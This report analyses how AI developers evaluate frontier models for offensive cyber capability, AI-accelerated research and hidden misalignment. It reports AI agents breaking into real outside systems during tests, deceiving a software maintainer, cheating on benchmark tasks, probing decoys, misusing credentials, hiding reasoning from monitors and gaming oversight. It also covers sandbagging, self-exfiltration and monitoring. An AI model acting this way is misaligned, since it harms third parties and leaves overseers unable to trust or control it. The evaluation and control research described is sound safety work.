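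OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into hardened software, while Irregular did not. Much of this difference may come from the test conditions, since OpenAI gave Astra web access and Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. The two may also define "hardened" differently, and neither has published enough detail about its targets for an outsider to compare them.

The case for Critical therefore combines in-depth evidence on two hardened targets with broad evidence on softer ones. That falls slightly short of a strict reading of "many". Applying the rating still seems right, because the alternative was to wait for successful attacks on more systems while the model ran under weaker controls. The evidence would be more convincing if OpenAI said how many hardened targets its experts tried, since two successes in two attempts would be stronger evidence than two in ten.

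Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model, to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. These results do not settle whether the model meets the threshold's requirement of "many" systems, because hundreds of flaws in one kernel are not the same as flaws in many systems. The researchers also worked alongside the model, while the threshold requires it to succeed without human intervention. The results do illustrate what defenders lose when a developer restricts such a model, since Mozilla has already started to release repairs for the Firefox flaws.

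Anthropic's evidence overlaps with OpenAI's but is harder to compare with a fixed threshold. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic calls them its strongest models for cybersecurity and reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cyber tests. These include ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which OpenAI also uses. Shared benchmarks make it easier to compare companies if the test conditions match. But showing that one model beats its predecessor doesn't establish how close either is to enabling a catastrophe. OpenAI's claim that Astra meets a written standard has the advantage that readers can dispute it.

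### What a simulated network adds

The second way to reach Critical is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. A cyber range is a natural test of this. Until 2026, no publicly released model could finish The Last Ones, a UK AISI range consisting of a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to do so, though the network had no active defences.

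Each run takes hours, so testers often do few runs. Suppose one model completes a range in 3 of 10 runs and a later model completes it in 6 of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for the first model and about 26% to 88% for the second. Even if the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 37% of such comparisons. Ten runs can show that a model is able to finish the range, but they are far too few to show that the later model is better.

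Counting completed steps as well as completed runs helps somewhat, because it distinguishes a model that always stops near the end from one that never gets started. But steps differ in difficulty, and one hard step can stop every run at the same point.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy's designers modelled likely threats, had the security design reviewed and planted no route into the network. The model therefore had to find a weakness that nobody had intended, whereas the designers of an ordinary range plant a solution and so know that one exists.

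Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, at a median cost of $429, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. An unrelated infrastructure problem cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short, so leaving that run out is fair. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The gap between it and the two Astra models is far too wide to be luck, unlike a gap between 3 and 6 out of 10.

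A misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login credentials. Their starting position was like that of an intruder who had already got through the outer defences. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. The test therefore doesn't prove that the models can break into a hardened company. A real attacker would have to get in first and then avoid or outpace the people responding, and Irregular's results suggest that avoiding detection is one of Astra's weaker skills. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network in the next version.

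Even so, the result supports OpenAI's rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a rapid advance since April. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Engadget reported that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

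### When a test reaches real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents running ExploitGym broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Astra was not involved. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during evaluations.

Weak defenses make this more likely, but it can happen without them. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents. *It was in the system card*, a post on onyxdigital's personal blog, notes the company's statement that Claude had not found or exploited any complex vulnerabilities. The blog also reports 19 cases in 122 runs of another set of tests, with Claude Mythos 5 involved in 17 of the cases. In the most serious, an agent tried to deceive a real person who maintains open-source software. These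 counts are secondhand and deserve some caution. Still, if modest skill is enough to harm a poorly protected bystander, developers need to contain cyber tests even for models well below the Critical level.

Accidents like this are a predictable result of how capability tests work. To find out the most a model can do, testers switch off its safeguards, give it attack tools, set it a hard target and let it keep trying for hours. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the production safeguards in use at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary users, but it does little to make the next capability test safer, because that test will also have to run with safeguards off.

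A model may also leave the test because that is an easier way to get a good score. After the incident, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added honeypots, decoy systems that look like the infrastructure around a test. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of these tests, while Astra never tried. Business Today reports that on the same kind of honeypot test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time, up from 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes staying within the researchers' scope as one aim of the model's training.

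These are large improvements, but a rate of 0.07% is still too high to rely on the model to stay in bounds. Running all 869 ExploitGym challenges ten times each takes 8,690 runs, and about six of them would go out of bounds at that rate. The rate may be lower on ordinary tasks than on the hardest ones, but a model that recognises a honeypot may also behave better there than it would elsewhere. OpenAI warns in Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Good honeypot results are therefore a reason to expect fewer incidents, but they don't justify relaxing the containment.

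The incidents also affect how developers judge risk outside the tests. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions increased uncertainty after the disclosures about how models behaved in cyber evaluations.

### Containing the test

The most important precaution is to keep the test off the live internet. AISI ran Zero Energy offline, and Irregular's tests had no public internet access. Telling the model not to go online is no substitute, and a single program that blocks outgoing traffic is not enough for the strongest models. OpenAI tested Astra on 22 targets similar to software in its own internal systems, including programs that run code, read files or control outgoing traffic. Astra broke 10, including one of the three that control traffic, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke one of the 22. OpenAI says its security does not depend on these programs alone, because further layers surround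 them. Anyone testing such a model needs similar layers of protection.

Offline tests are somewhat less realistic, since a real attacker can look things up. Testers can partly make up for this by copying documentation and tools into the test environment beforehand. Tests that need web access, as OpenAI's browser assessment did, should be rare and constantly supervised.

Before each run, someone should also check the scope, meaning the exact list of systems the model may touch. The network should enforce that list, and a person who did not build the environment should try to reach something outside it. AISI's team had spent five months on the Zero Energy range and still gave the models access it hadn't intended. The mistake affected only the interpretation of a result because the internet was off, but a similar mistake in a connected environment could have affected a third party.

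Monitoring has to be able to stop a run in progress. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra-based models with tools, and its system alerts people who can shut the work down. This matters for runs that continue overnight or use dozens of subagents.

The monitor also needs to see both the model's actions and its written reasoning. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot and gave one monitor only the model's written reasoning. That monitor caught every successful attack when Astra didn't know about the monitor, but far fewer when it did. In some of those attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them.

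Outside testers need the same protections, but they often run a developer's model on their own equipment. On August 7, OpenAI said it would give its testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations. A recommendation seems too weak for a model with its safeguards switched off. The developer could instead ask the partner to show first that its setup works, perhaps by running a harmless program that tries to escape.

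Testers should decide in advance whom to tell when something goes wrong. If a model finds an unknown software flaw, they need to tell the software's maker quickly and before the public finds out. OpenAI had Astra write reports and fixes for the flaws it found, sent the findings to the maintainers and withheld the product names. If a model reaches an outside system, testers need to immediately tell the system's owner and other developers that run the same test. Anthropic also uses ExploitGym, so a weakness in that benchmark's environment would affect Anthropic too.

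The last precaution is to stop testing until the fault is found and repaired. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It then continued smaller work under stricter rules, and didn't restart its large training run until August 28. Halts are expensive, and testers will be under pressure to call the fault minor. A halt is easier to maintain if the developer has written down beforehand which events trigger it, who can order it, and what evidence that person needs before testing resumes.

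## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Developers track automated AI research because it could produce more capable models before the safeguards for them are ready. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to build safeguards for the next level of capability and would reach that level in 18 months at the old pace, leaving six months to spare. If AI doubles the pace, the developer reaches that level in nine months, three months before the safeguards are ready.

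AI may speed up work on safeguards too, but a developer can't count on that work keeping pace with capabilities research. OpenAI has responded partly by putting more people on safety and alignment. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that documented human effort in these areas rose by 77% between January and September 2026.

Developers combine several indirect measures of this danger because no single test measures it. A direct measure would compare how fast a whole company improves its models with how fast it would have done so without AI, but nobody can observe the latter.

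### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's High level depends on how valuable a model's help is, measured against a mid-career engineer and a 2024 baseline. Its Critical level depends on full automation, and one sign of that under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

Anthropic's threshold lies between these two. A model reaches it when AI causes a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The threshold was different in 2025. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that the company planned to add protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher or speed up scaling too much.

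A test based on replacing a person can miss a large speedup, because a model can make research much faster long before it replaces anyone. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A doubling test covers this case because it applies whether people or models do the work.

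The doubling test requires months of data to establish that a doubling is sustained, so a developer may confirm the result only after the faster progress has already produced new models. The developer also has to work out how much of the acceleration AI caused.

### Research tasks and time horizons

In a research-task benchmark, a model gets a small, self-contained problem, such as making a training program run faster, and a program checks the result. These tests are cheap to run and allow comparisons between models, but they don't measure how well a model chooses what to work on, and models soon reach the maximum score. *wunan's shortform* relays a complaint that all the AI research tests in one Anthropic system card were close to saturation, which left little evidence against an imminent acceleration.

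METR's time horizon has a less obvious ceiling. METR records how long skilled people take over each task in a large set, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

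In June 2026 METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three without cheating, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the testers drop those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

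The highest time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, the difference between scoring rules equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider the estimates robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Counting cheating as failure seems best for estimating research speed, since a researcher can't use a faked result. But the resulting low estimate may understate what the model could do without cheating, and finding out would require closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks where it cheated.

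Even a reliable time horizon on benchmark tasks is weak evidence of how much work a researcher can hand over. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's figures with data on real tasks inside two companies. METR's benchmark horizon at an 80% success rate had reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. On real research tasks, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes for Google's models and, after an adjustment for faulty tasks and tools, 16 minutes for OpenAI's.

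These numbers are compatible with OpenAI's statement that agents complete nearly half of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI estimated a 46% success rate on those tasks in October and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the curve above to these two points, with about 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths, gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The two horizons are far apart because success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and agents fail many short tasks for reasons other than length.

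Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long a task a model can safely take over. His comparison is weaker evidence of how far the benchmark is off, because researchers' own tasks are messier than the benchmark's and METR's times come from people less expert in the particular work.

### Agents at work

OpenAI's internal data have the advantage of covering real research. In March, agents succeeded at only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour ones. The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

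However, researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this may account for part of the improvement. The measured improvement could be too high if researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more suitable tasks, or too low if they come to trust agents and delegate harder ones. OpenAI could separate changes in task choice from improvements in the agents by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

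Usage figures are even weaker evidence of progress. In October the median OpenAI researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, and agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. But unproductive agent work also raises both figures. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* points out that people may have to correct mistakes in work that looks finished, and that more research activity doesn't establish faster scientific progress. The number of experiments per researcher is also weak evidence. It reached a record in August, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that researchers had also gained more computing power.

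### Asking the staff

Staff surveys can capture benefits that don't appear in task data, such as ideas that a researcher would not have tried alone, but it is easy to get badly wrong results from them. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and one person's productivity is not the same as the company's speed.

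This caution is justified. In a controlled experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. Today's models are far better, so AI tools probably no longer slow developers down, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

OpenAI tried to make the question more concrete by asking 101 research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. It's harder to answer carelessly when the trade involves losing colleagues, but the trade was hypothetical. The survey also measures what agents are worth to a team already organised around them, which may be more than they have added to its speed.

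### Why GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model rated High for self-improvement that OpenAI has released to the public. GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, did not reach the threshold.

The most direct published evidence is another small survey, in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. The survey question closely follows the wording of the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the share who prefer the model runs from about 82% to almost 100%, so chance is not a serious concern. How OpenAI picked the 28 researchers and whether "the newest internal model" was Astra or a later model matter more.

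An AI assistant that often fails can still be worth more than a reliable one if its failures are easy to spot and waste little time or money. An engineer who completed only 46% of half-day tasks would not keep the job, but agents with that success rate can be useful because a researcher can run many of them at once. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that by mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents simultaneously, and over 10% were running at least 16.

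Neither the survey nor the company-wide figures on agents give a reason for placing Sol below the threshold, because they don't compare the two models. To compare them, researchers would have to use both on the same kinds of work. Readers can check OpenAI's system card for how far apart the two models are on the tests for the High level. If Sol falls just short, the difference in rating may reflect where the cut-off was set more than how the models differ.

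OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the central ideas behind both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they developed ideas with Codex, and one credited it with key insights. These accounts are compatible with High, which requires a good assistant, and are evidence against full automation.

### How Claude can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace

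In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 does not meet the company's doubling threshold. That month it also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though "leading" still involves human supervision. The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which rates how work is divided between AI and people.

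These two statements can both be true because the work that AI doesn't speed up sets a limit on the whole. If a share f of the work becomes k times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If 60% of the work in a 100-day project becomes five times faster, those 60 days shrink to 12. The other 40 days remain, so the project takes 52 days and the overall speed-up is 100/52, or about 1.9.

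| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up on that share | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 5 times | 1.26 |
| 26% | Instant | 1.35 |
| 60% | 5 times | 1.92 |
| 62.5% | 5 times | 2.00 |
| 60% | Instant | 2.50 |

Even if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. To double the pace, the other 74% would also have to go about 1.5 times faster. That is plausible, since Claude helps with much of the work it doesn't lead. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 system card estimated an overall speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The 26% figure therefore neither contradicts nor supports Anthropic's negative finding.

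The same formula makes sense of the employees' twelvefold estimate. If AI made about half of the research process 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up would again be about 1.9 times.

The calculation simplifies research to a sequence of steps. It also requires f to be a share of the time the work took before AI, which an index of who leads the work may not measure. It does show the bottleneck moving to the work that AI doesn't speed up, which grows from 40% of the total time to 77% in the 100-day project. Help Net Security notes that tasks that are hard to automate could hold back progress in this way, and that computing power could become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

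### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR published a much more direct estimate on November 5, after about 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the true acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times.

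Anthropic's threshold counts only the acceleration that AI causes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with much uncertainty. The pace rose by 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. If the 80% share is right, the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate for AI alone to have doubled it. But 2.25 is well inside METR's interval, so the estimate doesn't rule out that Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

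Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as saying that the threshold already appears crossed, based on her reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy. The central estimate falls slightly short of establishing this, but treating the threshold as crossed would be cautious and would match how developers have handled similar doubt in biology and cybersecurity.

Sceptics have other explanations for the acceleration. Naam argues that much of it came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This only partly addresses the economists' finding, because money also pays for experiments, data and staff.

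A new training method can speed up AI progress whether or not AI helped to invent it, so the cause of an acceleration matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

METR also says its own figure may be too high, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and because growth may have been unusually slow in the years METR uses for comparison. The acceleration looks far smaller at OpenAI, whose internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measures for the industry's best models since late 2024. The two indices aren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but it would probably still show a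 doubling.

### When the company measures itself

Each of these internal series comes from a company that would face new obligations if the number got too high. The company also chooses which models to include, which can change the result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it also included newer, unreleased models. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

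Developers have conflicting incentives when they measure themselves. A company that is about to sell shares, as Anthropic was in November, may want investors to hear that its research is accelerating. OpenAI gave its own model the High rating, and Mowshowitz commends it for doing so. Self-measurement therefore makes the figures less reliable, but a reader can't infer from it whether they are too high or too low.

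Purely external measurement isn't a good substitute. Outsiders can test released models, but the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when its internal models are included. METR's access solved this problem, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

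The roadmap argument is reasonable for research methods but much less convincing for a plain series of scores and dates, which would let outsiders recalculate the acceleration without learning how Anthropic achieved it.

OpenAI has since published a series of this kind. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by Mowshowitz, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers compare their models by log-perplexity. This is the average of −log p over a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, so a lower value means better prediction. The measure needs no grader and is hard to saturate. But it covers only pretraining, and scores aren't comparable when models divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI's series shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable,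 so a developer could make rapid progress that this measure would not show.

An index of benchmark scores that includes unreleased models is probably the best available guide to overall speed, while task data and surveys provide evidence about the cause. A developer can make the index considerably more trustworthy by fixing the baseline period, the list of tests and the rule for including models before seeing the results, and by letting embedded outside evaluators calculate it.

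## Assessing misalignment when models can recognise a test

To judge how much risk comes from the model itself, an assessor needs to know how the model would behave unobserved. A test can't show this directly, because the model is being observed during the test. A model can get a perfect score even if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested.

Suppose, for illustration, that assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency. Their tests would expose the tendency 80% of the time if the model mistook them for real work, and a model without it always passes. A clean result then lowers the probability to about 2%. But if there is a 50% chance that a model with the tendency recognises the tests and behaves well throughout, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 6%. If that chance is 90%, the probability stays above 9%, so the assessors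 have learned almost nothing.

Developers therefore need more than test scores to argue that the risk is low. Anthropic argues mainly that its models can't hide serious misbehaviour, while OpenAI relies more on evidence that its model tends not to misbehave.

### Anthropic's argument, claim by claim

Anthropic made its case in its August 2026 risk report, which covers its models as of July 15, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the argument and objects to much of it.

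Anthropic counts a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Honest mistakes don't count. The company lists eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. It could hold back its effort across safety research, or undermine particular projects. It could plant flaws in code or poison training data to help a later model. It could copy itself out of the company, or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

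Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is what the company already has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, which means that it appears across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, which means that it appears only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

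Eight claims support the conclusion. The last column gives an example of what would undermine each one.

| | Anthropic's claim | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to get around oversight on purpose) | A model that can plan or act without leaving evidence |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | A familiar bad habit in a model with much more access |
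| 3 | Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Clean tests that models passed because they recognised them |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low, with less confidence | A trigger that never occurs in testing, such as certainty that nobody is watching |
| 5 | The company is likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Harmful actions in places that nobody monitors |
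| 6 | It is somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from pervasive misalignment | Monitoring that fails for the same reason the tests did |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Serious harm by a route that isn't on the list |
| 8 | Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A skilled insider or attacker who plants it |

Anthropic gives four grounds for Claim 3:

- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no severe pervasive misalignment, and the company believes it would have noticed.
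- When researchers deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, the bad behaviour was easy to spot. Anthropic has become less confident in this ground since the Hugging Face incident.
- A model is unlikely to behave well all through training and badly only in use.
- The company's alignment assessment, its programme of behavioural tests and audits, is robust enough that evaluation awareness only partly undermines it.

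These grounds are less independent than they look, because the first and fourth both assume Claim 1, that misaligned models leave visible signs. The second has a different weakness, because a tendency that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be cruder than one that survives ordinary training.

### Why so much depends on covert capabilities

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. In the formula, that would raise two of the three factors. Suppose that pervasive misalignment has a 1% probability, that it would cause a catastrophe one time in ten, and that the company would prevent half of those catastrophes. The risk is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05%. If Claim 1 is false and the model has strong covert capabilities, clean test results are weaker evidence against misalignment, so its probability might be 5%. Monitoring also works less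 well, so the company might prevent only a tenth of the catastrophes. The risk is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.45%, which is nine times as high.

The evidence for Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models do poorly when testers ask them to reason opaquely, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions or choose a safe moment to act. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise.

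Claim 5 rests partly on repetition. A model would probably have to try something harmful many times, and the company needs to catch it only once. If monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of 30 is about 96%. But if the model acts only where it expects no monitoring, the attempts aren't independent and all 30 could go unnoticed.

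Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one set of evaluations, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and the company found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Anthropic could find the cases once it looked, but Claim 5 requires it to notice in time.

Claim 7 is the hardest to check. Mowshowitz argues that handling eight listed dangers is good evidence about unlisted ones only if the company hadn't prepared specifically for those eight. He also objects to a threat model built around intentional harm, because much of the damage at OpenAI was incidental. The agents corrupted part of the training pipeline while pursuing something else. His criticism of the scope seems fair, though a broader threat model would be even harder to argue about claim by claim.

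Anthropic could once argue more easily that its models were safe, because their abilities were limited. The first general claim in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, as listed by METR (2025), was that the model was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. Current models can work alone for hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR (2026), the first general claim was that a model trained under Anthropic's standard practices is "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) similarly relied on prior expectations and the alignment assessment. As models became more competent, the case for safety came to depend on the models' goals and their ability to hide them, which are both harder to test than competence.

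### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The executive summary of the Mythos 5 system card called alignment risk "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the body of the card. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August the company raised its estimate to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

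Anthropic had not found dangerous goals in a model. It said that the claims still implied very low risk through the eight pathways, and that it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agrees with the rating and points out that Claim 8, which puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", would have led to a rating of at least "low" anyway.

Becoming less certain was the right response. In the incidents, models acted outside their limits without the company noticing, which weakens the evidence for several claims. The incidents only slightly weaken Claim 2, however. Anthropic describes Claude's actions as misaligned but narrow in scope. The models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and in some cases they tried to end the task.

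The change from "very low" to "low" is also hard to interpret because the ratings are words rather than numbers, so a reader can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk doubled or rose tenfold. The June correction suggests that the two ratings are close enough that Anthropic confused them in its own summary.

### What OpenAI tested on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a much larger set of behavioural results and compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol. The first three tests in this table use the highest reasoning effort, and only the last two rows include the protections that OpenAI adds around the model.

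| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get past a refusal by an automatic reviewer of its commands | 5% | None |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access barrier at work | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted decoys during very hard cyber tasks | 55.4% | None |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
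| Received a severe flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so the model can't have learned the answers. OpenAI says it did not build training environments to match the decoy test, but Astra's training did penalise cheating on other tasks. The result is therefore some evidence that what Astra learned about not cheating carried over to a new situation, although such training could also teach a model to be suspicious of easy opportunities.

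The replay of coding tasks is the most realistic of these tests. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex. For each one, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had each model write a new final turn. Another AI model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded the result from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

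Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the models were equally prone to such actions, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a service's secret credential and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, even though it received fewer flags overall.

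Neither model received a level 4 flag, which is for actions that belong to a broader misaligned plan. However, zero cases in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 18,000, or about 55 such actions per million tasks. The replay also covers only one turn at a time, so it would probably miss a plan that developed over a long conversation. The replay is therefore good evidence about common overreach but much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes.

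OpenAI added limitations to the card six days after publishing it. It clarified which tests it had written after training and how the decoy test related to the Hugging Face incident. It also told readers to weigh the absence of failures against evaluation awareness, the limits of monitoring and the failures that remained. The additions changed no scores, but anyone who read the card on the first day had less context for interpreting "no attacks".

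AISI's results in the same card show why the context matters, because Astra never touched OpenAI's decoys but did go out of bounds in AISI's test. The institute simulated hard cyber exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

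### Recognising a test and underperforming on purpose

A model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem, may include remarks that the task could be a test. OpenAI found such remarks in 9.6% of Astra's replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found them in 50.6% of its samples from Astra at the highest reasoning effort.

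A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, so recognition alone doesn't invalidate a result. OpenAI therefore separately counts "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it and acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the result less meaningful.

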